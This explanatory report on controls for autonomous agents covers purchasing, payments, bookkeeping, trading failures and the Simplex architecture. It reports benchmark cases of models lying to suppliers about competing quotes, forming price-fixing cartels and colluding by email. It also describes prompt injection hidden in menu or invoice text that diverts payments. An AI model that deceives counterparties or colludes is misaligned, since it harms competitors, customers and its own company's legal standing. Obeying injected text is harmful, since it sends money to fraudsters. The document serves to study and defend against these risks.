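The agent reports a price of €33.32 per valve, a saving of 17%. But the new supplier, unlike the usual one, doesn't test its valves, so the factory spends €3 testing each valve, or €2,100 in all. It also pays €600 to store the valves that don't fit in its warehouse. Seventy valves fail the test, and the supplier won't refund them. The company has spent €26,024 on 630 working valves, or €41.31 each, which is more than it paid before.

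If the company had waited the usual 30 days, it could have refused to pay for the faulty valves, and each working valve would have cost €38.29. The larger order from the cheaper vendor would still have saved money. By paying early, the company got a €476 discount but lost the chance to withhold €2,380.

The problem in this example was the agent's incomplete goal, not deception. The goal included the purchase price but left out the costs of testing, storage and faulty goods. The company could tell the agent to minimise the cost per working valve instead, but someone first has to notice what is missing. An experienced buyer would probably have asked about testing without being told to.

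Vending-Bench has the same weakness because its score counts only money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. The model also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. A company whose agent fixed prices could break competition law even if every price it charged passed a check against cost.

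Honesty has not improved steadily from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, although the model still joined some cartels and earned less than its predecessors. Dishonesty may not be needed for profit. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, that the model beat Claude Opus 4.7 without lying to suppliers in a version of Vending-Bench where agents compete.

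In the July 2026 contest, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated their prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

### Sellers that exploit the buying agent

If the new vendor had advertised a test certificate it didn't have, a better goal would not have helped the agent, because it would have calculated the cost per working valve from a false claim. Someone would have had to check the certificate with the body that supposedly issued it.

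Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested how well agents resist such sellers. Microsoft researchers led the study, which simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Agents represented both sides. A customer's agent had to find, say, a restaurant with particular dishes and outdoor seating, and its gain was

gain = value × fit − price

The fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, a suitable order at that price gains $20 and an unsuitable one loses $20.

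When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, some models came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, the agents made worse choices when they got more results. Increasing the number of results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found.

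Some sellers invented awards or customer reviews, or warned of food poisoning at their rivals. Others used prompt injection, which hides instructions to the agent in ordinary text such as a menu description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attacks, but prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative seller. This suggests that stronger models can resist the cruder tricks, though the researchers used a fixed set of attacks, and a real seller can keep changing its text until an attack works.

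Sellers could also gain an advantage by answering quickly. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some tests. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but a company that buys this way may never consider a cheaper quote that arrives a minute later. Its purchasing software could hold all quotes until a deadline and then show them to the agent together, as a batch auction does with orders for shares. The stronger models would probably treat the quotes in such a list fairly, since they showed little preference for any position in a list of search results.

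A buyer can also lose to a better negotiator without being tricked. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, with no person approving any of them. In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly assigned some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku as a buyer and got $2.68 more as a seller. The buyer's advantage was around 12% of the average price, which was about $20. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

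People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, compared with 4.05 for deals by the stronger agent. The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, so the size of the price gap may not carry over to companies. A company could easily overlook such a gap, though, because the order, receipt and invoice would all show the price its agent agreed to. To find it, someone would have to compare that price with other quotes or what other buyers pay.

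One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had interviewed him for less than ten minutes before it began trading. A company can avoid such needless orders more easily than a household can, by having the agent check the stock records first.

### Small orders that add up

Chandra also warns that many permitted actions can add up to an exposure that nobody meant to approve, even if the agent has a sensible goal and every seller is honest.

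Suppose an agent may place any order up to €25,000 and orders €20,000 worth of parts a day. Goods arrive after 10 days, and payment is due 30 days after that. The amount the company has committed to but not yet paid is

unpaid commitments = value ordered per day × days from order to payment

This comes to €20,000 × 40, or €800,000, although no single order exceeds €25,000. If the agent negotiates 35 more days to pay, as Walmart's chatbot did on average, the total rises to €1.5 million with no change in what it orders. Paying later leaves more cash in the bank at first, so a manager who watches only the bank account may think spending has fallen.

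A daily limit on payments acts too late, because by the time it blocks a payment, the company has owed the money for weeks and would break a contract by refusing to pay. The purchasing system has to refuse any new order that would push the total of all open orders over a limit. A limit that allows €800,000 of routine orders won't stop the agent from splitting a €60,000 purchase into three orders that are each below the limit on single orders, so the system also has to add up recent orders for the same item or with the same supplier. If several agents buy for the company, they need a shared limit on open orders, because ten agents with separate limits of €500,000 can commit the company to €5 million.

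A limit on total spending doesn't prevent dependence on a single supplier. If the same vendor is slightly cheaper every time, it may win 30 orders in a row, leaving the factory with no other source of valves if that vendor fails. The company can limit each supplier's share, though it will sometimes pay more. It also needs someone who can raise the overall limit at short notice, or €800,000 of routine orders may use up the limit and delay an urgent €300 gasket.

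## Payments, accounts and trading without approval

A limit on open orders caps what a purchasing agent can commit a company to buy. Paying for the goods adds another risk, because it is harder to recover money sent to the wrong bank account than to cancel a mistaken order. Finance departments faced this risk long before they had agents, and they managed it mainly by requiring more than one person to move money.

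### Why finance divides the work

If one clerk can add a supplier to the company's records, approve its invoices and release the payments, that clerk can invent a supplier, give it a friend's bank account and pay it €20,000 for valves that never existed. An honest clerk who mistypes an account number can also send money to a stranger without anyone else checking. Companies therefore have one person request a payment, another approve it, and a third person or a separate system execute it. Fraud then usually takes at least two people, and someone else has a chance to catch an honest mistake.

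An agent with permission to do all three jobs removes this protection. PYMNTS argues that such authority is a bigger risk than an agent's tendency to make things up. A fraudster could exploit even an honest agent by hiding an instruction in the text of an invoice, as some sellers did in the simulated market run by Bansal and colleagues. An agent that followed the instruction could add the fraudster's account, approve the invoice and pay it.

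Dividing the work among three agents helps little if they run on the same model and read the same invoice, because their errors are likely to be correlated. It helps more if the requesting agent cannot make payments and the approval relies on something other than the invoice, such as bank details the supplier confirmed by phone.

### Approving one exact payment

A manager's approval gives little protection if the agent can change the payment afterwards. If approving €19,680 for the valve supplier unlocks the agent's general power to pay, the agent could then send a different amount, or the right amount to the wrong account. According to PYMNTS, chief financial officers are moving approval outside the agent and tying it to an exact amount, recipient and account.

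*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, applies this to a bank. The client reviews the payment in the bank's own interface, so the agent cannot misdescribe it. The approval covers details including the payee, account, amount, currency and date. If any of these details changes, the client has to approve the payment again.

*Provable Authority* (2026) and *Provable Compliance* (2026), two related proposals for payment software, describe how a company could enforce such an approval. For a routine invoice of $3,800, the process runs roughly like this:

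1. The agent writes out the payment in a standard form, and software computes a digest from it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single detail.
2. A ledger reserves $3,800 of the agent's spending allowance.
3. A gateway issues an authorisation for that digest, which expires after a set time and works only once.
4. The software that sends the payment computes the digest again. If it matches, the software uses up the authorisation and pays.

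If the agent changes the account number after the authorisation, the digests no longer match and the payment fails. If it tries to pay twice, the second attempt fails because the first used up the authorisation. The reservation stops simultaneous payments from exceeding the allowance between them. Without it, two $3,000 payments submitted at the same moment could both appear to fit within a remaining allowance of $4,000.

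In *Provable Compliance*, the agent can make a $3,800 payment without a person approving it because a manager has authorized the agent in advance to pay for approved cloud services, up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The monthly limit allows at most six payments of $3,800. For a payment above $25,000, *Provable Authority* requires two people to approve the same digest, so the agent cannot show them different versions.

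Binding an approval to a payment ensures that the company pays what someone approved, but the approver may still have been wrong. If a manager approves a forged invoice with a fraudster's account number, the software will send the money to the fraudster. *Provable Authority* therefore also calls for separate evidence that the payee and the destination account are genuine.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

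Nobody has time to approve each order on a stock exchange, partly because traders compete on speed, so firms depend on limits that software enforces. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, discovered gaps in its limits on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, traces the failure back nine years.

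Knight's router divided each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the move.

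In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to the router's servers over several days but missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the work. The flag therefore started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

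At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already met. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that those requests were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. Senior staff saw large positions building up, but their monitoring screen didn't display the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers tried to repair the router while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

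Over about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion short, so it would have to buy those shares back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

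Knight could have stopped the failure at several points.

| When | Check | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Retest Power Peg after moving the counter | Reveals that Power Peg cannot stop |
| Late July 2012 | A second technician compares all eight servers | Finds the missed server before it trades |
| 8:01 to 9:30 on 1 August | Someone investigates the emails | Leaves up to an hour and a half to fix the fault |
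| From 9:30, where orders leave the router | Software compares outgoing orders with customers' orders | Blocks the surplus orders as they begin |
| From 9:30, across the firm | Software refuses new orders above a capital limit | Caps the loss |

A second look at the servers would have been the easiest check and might have prevented the whole loss, but it would have caught only this kind of fault. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have stopped the surplus orders whatever their cause, and Knight already had the information to do this.

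Knight's surplus trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, which was enough to pass the limit within the first second. Even at a hundredth of that rate, an enforced limit would have stopped the trading in less than a minute and a half. The account also held positions from other sources, so Knight might have needed a higher limit to avoid blocking ordinary business. At the average rate, a limit fifty times higher would still have stopped the router within a minute.

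Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system, but the SEC found that the firm didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader in Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. Each unit of the share index was worth about $7,700, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

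The trader did check the size of the order, using a figure that multiplied the number of units by the price. But a data feed was down and the system had set the price to −1, so the screen displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields displayed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, Citigroup's name for hard limits. Most came from soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once, and did. A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

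| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop 58 orders | −$248 billion |
| The trader confirms the rest | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejects seven orders | −$7 billion |
| The trading algorithm starts work on the rest | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend 242 orders, many partly complete | −$163 billion |
| Citigroup sells shares before the trader cancels | $1.4 billion |

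The algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, which left some time to notice the mistake. At 9:07, the trader opened a separate system that measured the desk's risk. It showed a growing bet of $800 million on a fall in share prices, when the trader had expected a bet on a rise. The trader found the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10, about 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell about 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

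The staff who monitored for such mistakes were slower. The usual monitoring team was on leave. The desk covering for it was answering clients' questions about the falling market and didn't realise that Citigroup's own order might be involved. Another team sent an email about the order 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled it.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks, criticises Citigroup for having no hard block in London on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had one, set at $4 billion, and according to the FCA a block of this kind would have cancelled the entire order. That limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so even a loose limit can stop an error this large, but this one would not have stopped a tenfold error of $580 million. London had a hard limit of $2 billion on the order for each company's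 shares, but the intended orders averaged about $166,000.

Knight had no approver, and Citigroup had one who confirmed an order for $196 billion. Neither firm had a hard limit on the total, and an approver is no substitute for one. An advocate of removing approvers could fairly cite Citigroup, because automatic controls blocked or suspended most of the order after the trader had clicked through without stopping any of it. But the same trader later found the error, while about $24.6 billion of orders could still trade, because the risk system measured the desk's actual position. The order screen had only repeated the number the trader entered.

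### Autonomy inside required limits

Securities regulators don't require a person to approve each order. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, in force since 2011, requires brokers with direct market access to have systems that block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. The systems must also block apparent duplicates and orders of an implausible price or size. The firm must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, draws the further lesson that brokers need controls to halt a system that behaves abnormally.

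The EU's main law on algorithmic trading, the directive MiFID II, covers trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. Firms that trade this way must set limits on their orders and be able to cancel all outstanding ones at once. The UK's rules, which come from the same directive, require firms to set limits that prevent mistaken orders and to fully test and properly monitor their systems. Two UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) describes the action by one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

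Regulators therefore already permit autonomy in trading, where software decides on each order and separate controls limit what it can do. But requiring limits does not ensure that they work. Knight had been subject to the US rule for more than a year, and its own compliance review had found its controls adequate. The reviewers had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

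In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup staff changed a control to suspend trading in a share after a price move of 15% instead of 5%. Nobody reviewed the change until after the mistaken order two years later. The PRA adds that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through several of them. A company that relies on a limit could send a deliberately oversized order through a test copy of the whole chain of systems to see where it stops.

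A payments department can adopt much of this. PYMNTS recommends transaction caps, instantly revocable permissions and a record of every action. The company can also compare the total leaving its bank account with the total of its approved invoices, a comparison Knight failed to make. These controls catch payments that are too large, too frequent or duplicated, but not €19,680 sent to the wrong supplier, just as Rule 15c3-5 doesn't catch a foolish trade of normal size.

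The limits for payments should probably be tighter as well, because a company that pays a fraudster may lose everything it sent. Knight, by contrast, could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, and it lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions.

### Agents that keep the books

A trading error can cost millions within minutes, whereas an error in a company's accounts may do little harm until someone relies on them months later. Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, built AccountingBench in 2025 to test how well models do accounting, using a year of financial data from a real software company. The models had to close the books each month, which means making the company's records agree with its bank statements, its bills and what its customers owe.

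Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that models came within 1% of the human accountants' figures after the first month, but errors then built up. According to the accountancy firm GMA CPA, the models also went back to recording costs when the company paid them instead of when it incurred them. If a company pays €12,000 in January for a year's insurance, its accounts should show a cost of €1,000 a month. A model that makes this mistake shows the full €12,000 in January and no insurance cost for the rest of the year.

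Each month's closing figures are the next month's opening figures, so an uncorrected error stays in the accounts. Suppose an agent's entries add a €2,000 error to a balance each month. If the errors are random and independent, some cancel out, and the typical error after a year is €2,000 × √12, or about €6,900. If the agent makes the same mistake every month, the error reaches €24,000. An agent that uses last month's entries to decide how to treat this month's is likely to repeat its mistakes.

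One slip can also spread through a single long task. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses its place while working through 20,000 invoice lines and applies every later adjustment to the wrong record. The adjustments' total could still be almost exactly right even if thousands of suppliers' balances were wrong.

Tests from 2026 suggest that agents do well at single entries but much worse at closing the books. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that leading models classified 2,000 transactions more accurately than outsourced accountants. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers, but Digits sells accounting software and has an interest in the result. ERP News describes a test by another vendor, DualEntry, in which models scored over 90% on classification and journal entries but far lower on the month-end close. DualEntry's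 *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports that the best model in a later round still failed about one task in six.

*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) found that agents failed more often at finding the right files or delivering the result in the right place than at arithmetic, so arithmetic may not be the main obstacle. Agents generally did better when the instructions specified the files and formats, which leaves them less to decide.

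*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed test, gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and irrelevant papers from fictional businesses. The models had to write journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a balance sheet. The best model, GPT-5, got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Gemini 3 Flash got 95% right at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 2% at the hardest.

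A company can easily fix some of these failures by using ordinary software to do the sums. When software added up DeepSeek Chat's entries, 47% of the resulting balance sheets were right, compared with 7% of those the model reported itself. Getting a model to use the right evidence is harder. In a smaller set of cases, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents, and firmly instructing it to cite carefully made almost no difference.

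GPT-5 ran with low reasoning effort, and stronger models have come out since, so current agents may score higher. The documents were cleaner than real ones, with no handwriting or missing pages.

### Why balanced books can be wrong

Accountants record each transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. When the company receives the valves and the supplier's invoice, it records €19,680 of stock and €19,680 that it owes. The books balance if total debits equal total credits. Checking the balance catches an entry with different amounts on its two sides, but misses most other mistakes because they affect both sides equally.

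| Mistake with the valve invoice | Do the books balance? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters €19,680 on one side and €16,980 on the other | No | The ledger |
| It leaves out the invoice | Yes | The supplier's own statement of what the company owes |
| It enters the invoice twice | Yes | A search for repeated invoice numbers |
| It enters €20,500 on both sides | Yes | The delivery record and the agreed price |
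| It records the valves as office supplies | Yes | Someone who knows what the valves are for |
| It invents an invoice | Yes | A search for the original document |

*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents working on accounting problems left some transactions out of their records, duplicated others and included some that had never happened. One agent recorded a payment with the note "sandwich", a word that didn't appear in the conversation it was working from.

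An agent that checks its work by making the books balance can become worse at identifying contradictions in the source documents. Tumpati and colleagues compared each model's balance sheet with its own entries, told the model where they differed and let it revise once. For three models, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But some document bundles contained contradictions, such as an invoice with the wrong total, and the right response was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. After the feedback, the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified contradictions fell by 52 percentage points, and Qwen 3 235B's rate fell by 17. The researchers explain that the feedback pushed the models towards reconciling the figures when they should have questioned the documents.

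Instead of forcing a match, human bookkeepers can put an amount they can't explain into a suspense account until someone investigates. An agent can do the same if the company limits how much the account may hold and assigns someone to clear it. Knight's $2 million account served a similar purpose for trades that its systems couldn't match to an order.

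## Automatic control of plants and computing infrastructure

A bookkeeper can leave an unexplained amount in a suspense account until Monday, but a filling tank will overflow if nobody acts. Factories have long left routine adjustments to feedback controllers and used separate safety equipment to stop the process if a controller fails.

Suppose a pump fills a 320 cm deep tank through a valve, and the operators want to keep the level near 200 cm and never above 300 cm. A controller reads the level every second and adjusts the valve, usually by PID control, which Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, traces to Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. PID is named after its three corrections. The proportional correction depends on how far the level is from 200 cm, so the controller closes the valve twice as far at 210 cm as at 205 cm. The integral correction grows while an error persists, so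 a level stuck at 202 cm eventually comes down. The derivative correction depends on how fast the level is changing, so the controller can react early to a sudden rise.

Each new reading shows the effect of the controller's last adjustment, whereas an agent that orders valves may wait weeks to see the effect of an order. But the controller depends on its sensor. If the sensor sticks at 190 cm, the controller will keep opening the valve while the tank overflows.

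Plants therefore add safety equipment with its own sensor and its own way of stopping the process. In this tank, a float switch at 310 cm could cut power to the pump whatever the controller was doing. The switch can't hold the level at 200 cm, but engineers can test its only function by lifting the float.

### A proven controller in reserve

Cutting the pump's power interrupts production, so engineers prefer to intervene earlier and more gently. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes one way to do this, the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, perhaps a neural network that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the process. Engineers also install a simpler baseline controller, certified in advance to keep the process within a safe region. A certified monitor, called the decision module, hands control to the baseline controller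 if the process could leave that region before the next check.

The monitor has to act before the process reaches its limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it is within all the limits, and recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system within them from then on. With the valve wide open, a level of 299 cm is admissible but not recoverable, because the valve cannot close in time.

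Suppose each centimetre of depth holds 20 litres and the pump delivers at most 40 litres a second. The level can then rise by at most 2 cm a second. The baseline controller closes the valve, which takes 10 seconds. If the flow falls steadily over that time, the level rises by at most another 10 cm, even if nothing leaves the tank. So the baseline controller can recover from any level up to 290 cm. The monitor checks once a second, and the level could rise 2 cm between checks, which gives

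switching level = limit − rise while the valve closes − (fastest rise × time between checks)

or 300 − 10 − (2 × 1) = 288 cm. If the level is just below 288 cm at one check, it will be below 290 cm at the next, when the monitor switches, and it will peak below 300 cm. This holds whatever the advanced controller does in between, so nobody has to trust it or understand it.

If the monitor checked only every five seconds, it would have to switch to the baseline controller at 280 cm, which would leave the advanced controller a smaller range to work in. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor instead predicts the next state from the advanced controller's command. Such a monitor could allow a command at 289 cm if it would raise the level by only half a centimetre. In that paper, the baseline controller must also stabilise the process before the advanced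 controller takes over again. Otherwise the two could swap control every few seconds as the level drifted above and below 288 cm.

The same design works where a person would have almost no time to react. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll and a pull.

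The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are correct. If a worn valve takes 20 seconds to close, the level can reach 310 cm, and the tank then depends on the float switch. If the level sensor reads 5 cm low, the level can reach 305 cm. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. An operating system fault that crashes the monitor or the baseline controller removes that protection, which is a good reason to wire the float switch directly to the pump.

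Finding the recoverable region takes a few lines of arithmetic for the tank, but it can be the hardest part for a complicated process. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this step limits how well engineers can design the switching. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that checks commands while the system runs, so engineers don't have to certify the baseline controller in advance. In one case study, these checks prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks in control occasionally issued unsafe commands.

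A company can use similar arithmetic to limit spending. If its agent can order €100,000 of goods a day and the company adds up open orders once a day, it must stop the agent when the total reaches €900,000 to keep that total below €1 million. But the company may have no equivalent of the baseline controller, because a supplier can refuse to cancel an order, whereas closing a valve reliably stops a tank from filling.

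### Learned controllers in service

Operators at Google's data centres used to apply the cooling settings that an AI system recommended. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they found this too much work and asked for the same savings without it. Google then let the system change the settings itself.

Every five minutes, neural networks took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain or that broke its safety constraints, and sent the best remaining ones to the data centre. There, a local control system checked them against its own constraints. Operators could switch the AI off at any time, and conventional rules would take over.

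Google reported a 12% improvement in cooling efficiency when autonomous control began and about 30% nine months later. It had confined the system to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. Google compared the results with its own past performance, so other changes at the data centres could account for part of the gain. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics had faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40% saving for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

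To save labour, Google removed the person who approved cooling settings. The case for doing so rested on the local checks and fallback rules rather than on a deadline, since a person can easily approve a setting within five minutes.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) later made a fairer comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, testing a similar controller on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. One method was to alternate daily between the learned controller and a conventional one, so that both faced similar weather. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

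The controller sampled 100,000 possible actions at a time and used its own predictions to reject unsafe ones. For a reading that had to stay below a limit, it kept an action only if

predicted reading + α × uncertainty ≤ limit

where α sets how cautious it is. Suppose the cooling water must not exceed 7.0°C. If the controller predicts 6.5°C with an uncertainty of 0.3°C, and α is 2, the total is 7.1°C and it rejects the action. It measured uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagreed. Those networks had all learned from the same data, so in an unprecedented heatwave they might agree on the same wrong prediction.

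The researchers say this self-verification could guarantee that the controller chose permitted settings, but not that later temperatures would stay within bounds, because that depended on the predictions being right. The building's management system therefore ran its own safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. A working data centre has since achieved savings of 14–21%, but *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) still finds that evidence from deployments lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

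A longer record comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by distillation. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators at one column adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not fully solved this problem. Yokogawa and the plant's owner, then JSR and now ENEOS Materials, turned to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. They gave the software control in stages.

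| Stage | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Learned on a model of the plant | Checked its behaviour against plant data |
| Six months of recommendations | Proposed valve settings | Reviewed them and entered the ones they accepted |
| 35-day test in early 2022 | Controlled the valves | Monitored the column |
| Routine use | Controls the valves | Can stop it and return to conventional control |

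During the test, the software ran the column for 840 hours with no manual takeovers and no off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) reported that, over almost a year, the software used 40% less steam than manual control and coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. ENEOS then formally adopted it. By 2026 it had been running for more than four years without problems caused by the model, according to the ENEOS manager who presented the project.

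The companies kept the plant's alarms and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and added rule-based limits on the software. The manager said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". But the companies did not report in their announcements how often those limits overruled the software, so an outsider can't tell how much of the clean record is due to the controller and how much to the equipment around it.

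All these figures come from the companies and concern one column, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. The 40% saving is relative to people adjusting valves by hand, so it isn't evidence of similar savings where a conventional controller already works well, and ENEOS left such controllers alone.

Yokogawa has since deployed several coordinated controllers of this kind to remove acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*. Yokogawa calls them agents, but they use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as the Yokkaichi controller, so their record provides little evidence about whether a language model could safely run a plant.

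### A validator that shared the mistake

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. Microsoft put the number of affected computers at about 8.5 million, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The file contained new patterns for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike sends such files to respond to new threats quickly, without changing the program on customers' computers.

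An automated validator had checked and approved the file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes this to a mismatch between a definitions file, which allowed patterns of this type to use 21 inputs, and the program on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. The validator relied on the definitions file, so it also expected 21. When the new pattern required the 21st input, the program tried to read past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

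Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the program never needed the missing item. The first patterns that CrowdStrike released also used a wildcard there. Several releases therefore succeeded without using the broken part, which made the system appear to work.

This was a failure of automated checking, not of autonomous decision-making, because people designed the patterns. The validator was separate from the program that crashed, but it checked the file against the same wrong definition that the file relied on, so their errors were correlated. Nobody had validated the definition against the program. Loading the file into the real program on a test computer, and making it use the new pattern, would have exposed the fault.

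CrowdStrike corrected the count and made the program check the length of the list before reading from it. It also began testing every new pattern and releasing them in stages. If it had sent the faulty file to a random 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Waiting an hour before the wider release would have delayed the new patterns for the other customers by an hour, which matters only if an attack that the patterns would stop arrives in that time.

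### A check that went out of date

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, on 19 and 20 October 2025 began with software that acted without human approval. Many AWS services depend on a database service called DynamoDB, whose address they look up in DNS, the internet's naming system. One program regularly writes a plan of which addresses to use, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, carry out the plans. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* describes how two Enactors interfered with each other.

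| Order of events | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that its plan is newer than the last one applied | |
| 2 | Runs into unusual delays | Applies a much newer plan |
| 3 | Replaces the newer plan with its own, now old, plan | Starts deleting old plans |
| 4 | | Deletes the old plan, although it is now in use |

The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair it.

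The slow Enactor's check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the Enactor relied on it. The usual remedy is to combine the check with the change, so that the software replaces a plan only if the plan in use at that moment is older. The payment software described earlier takes a similar precaution by recomputing a payment's digest just before paying.

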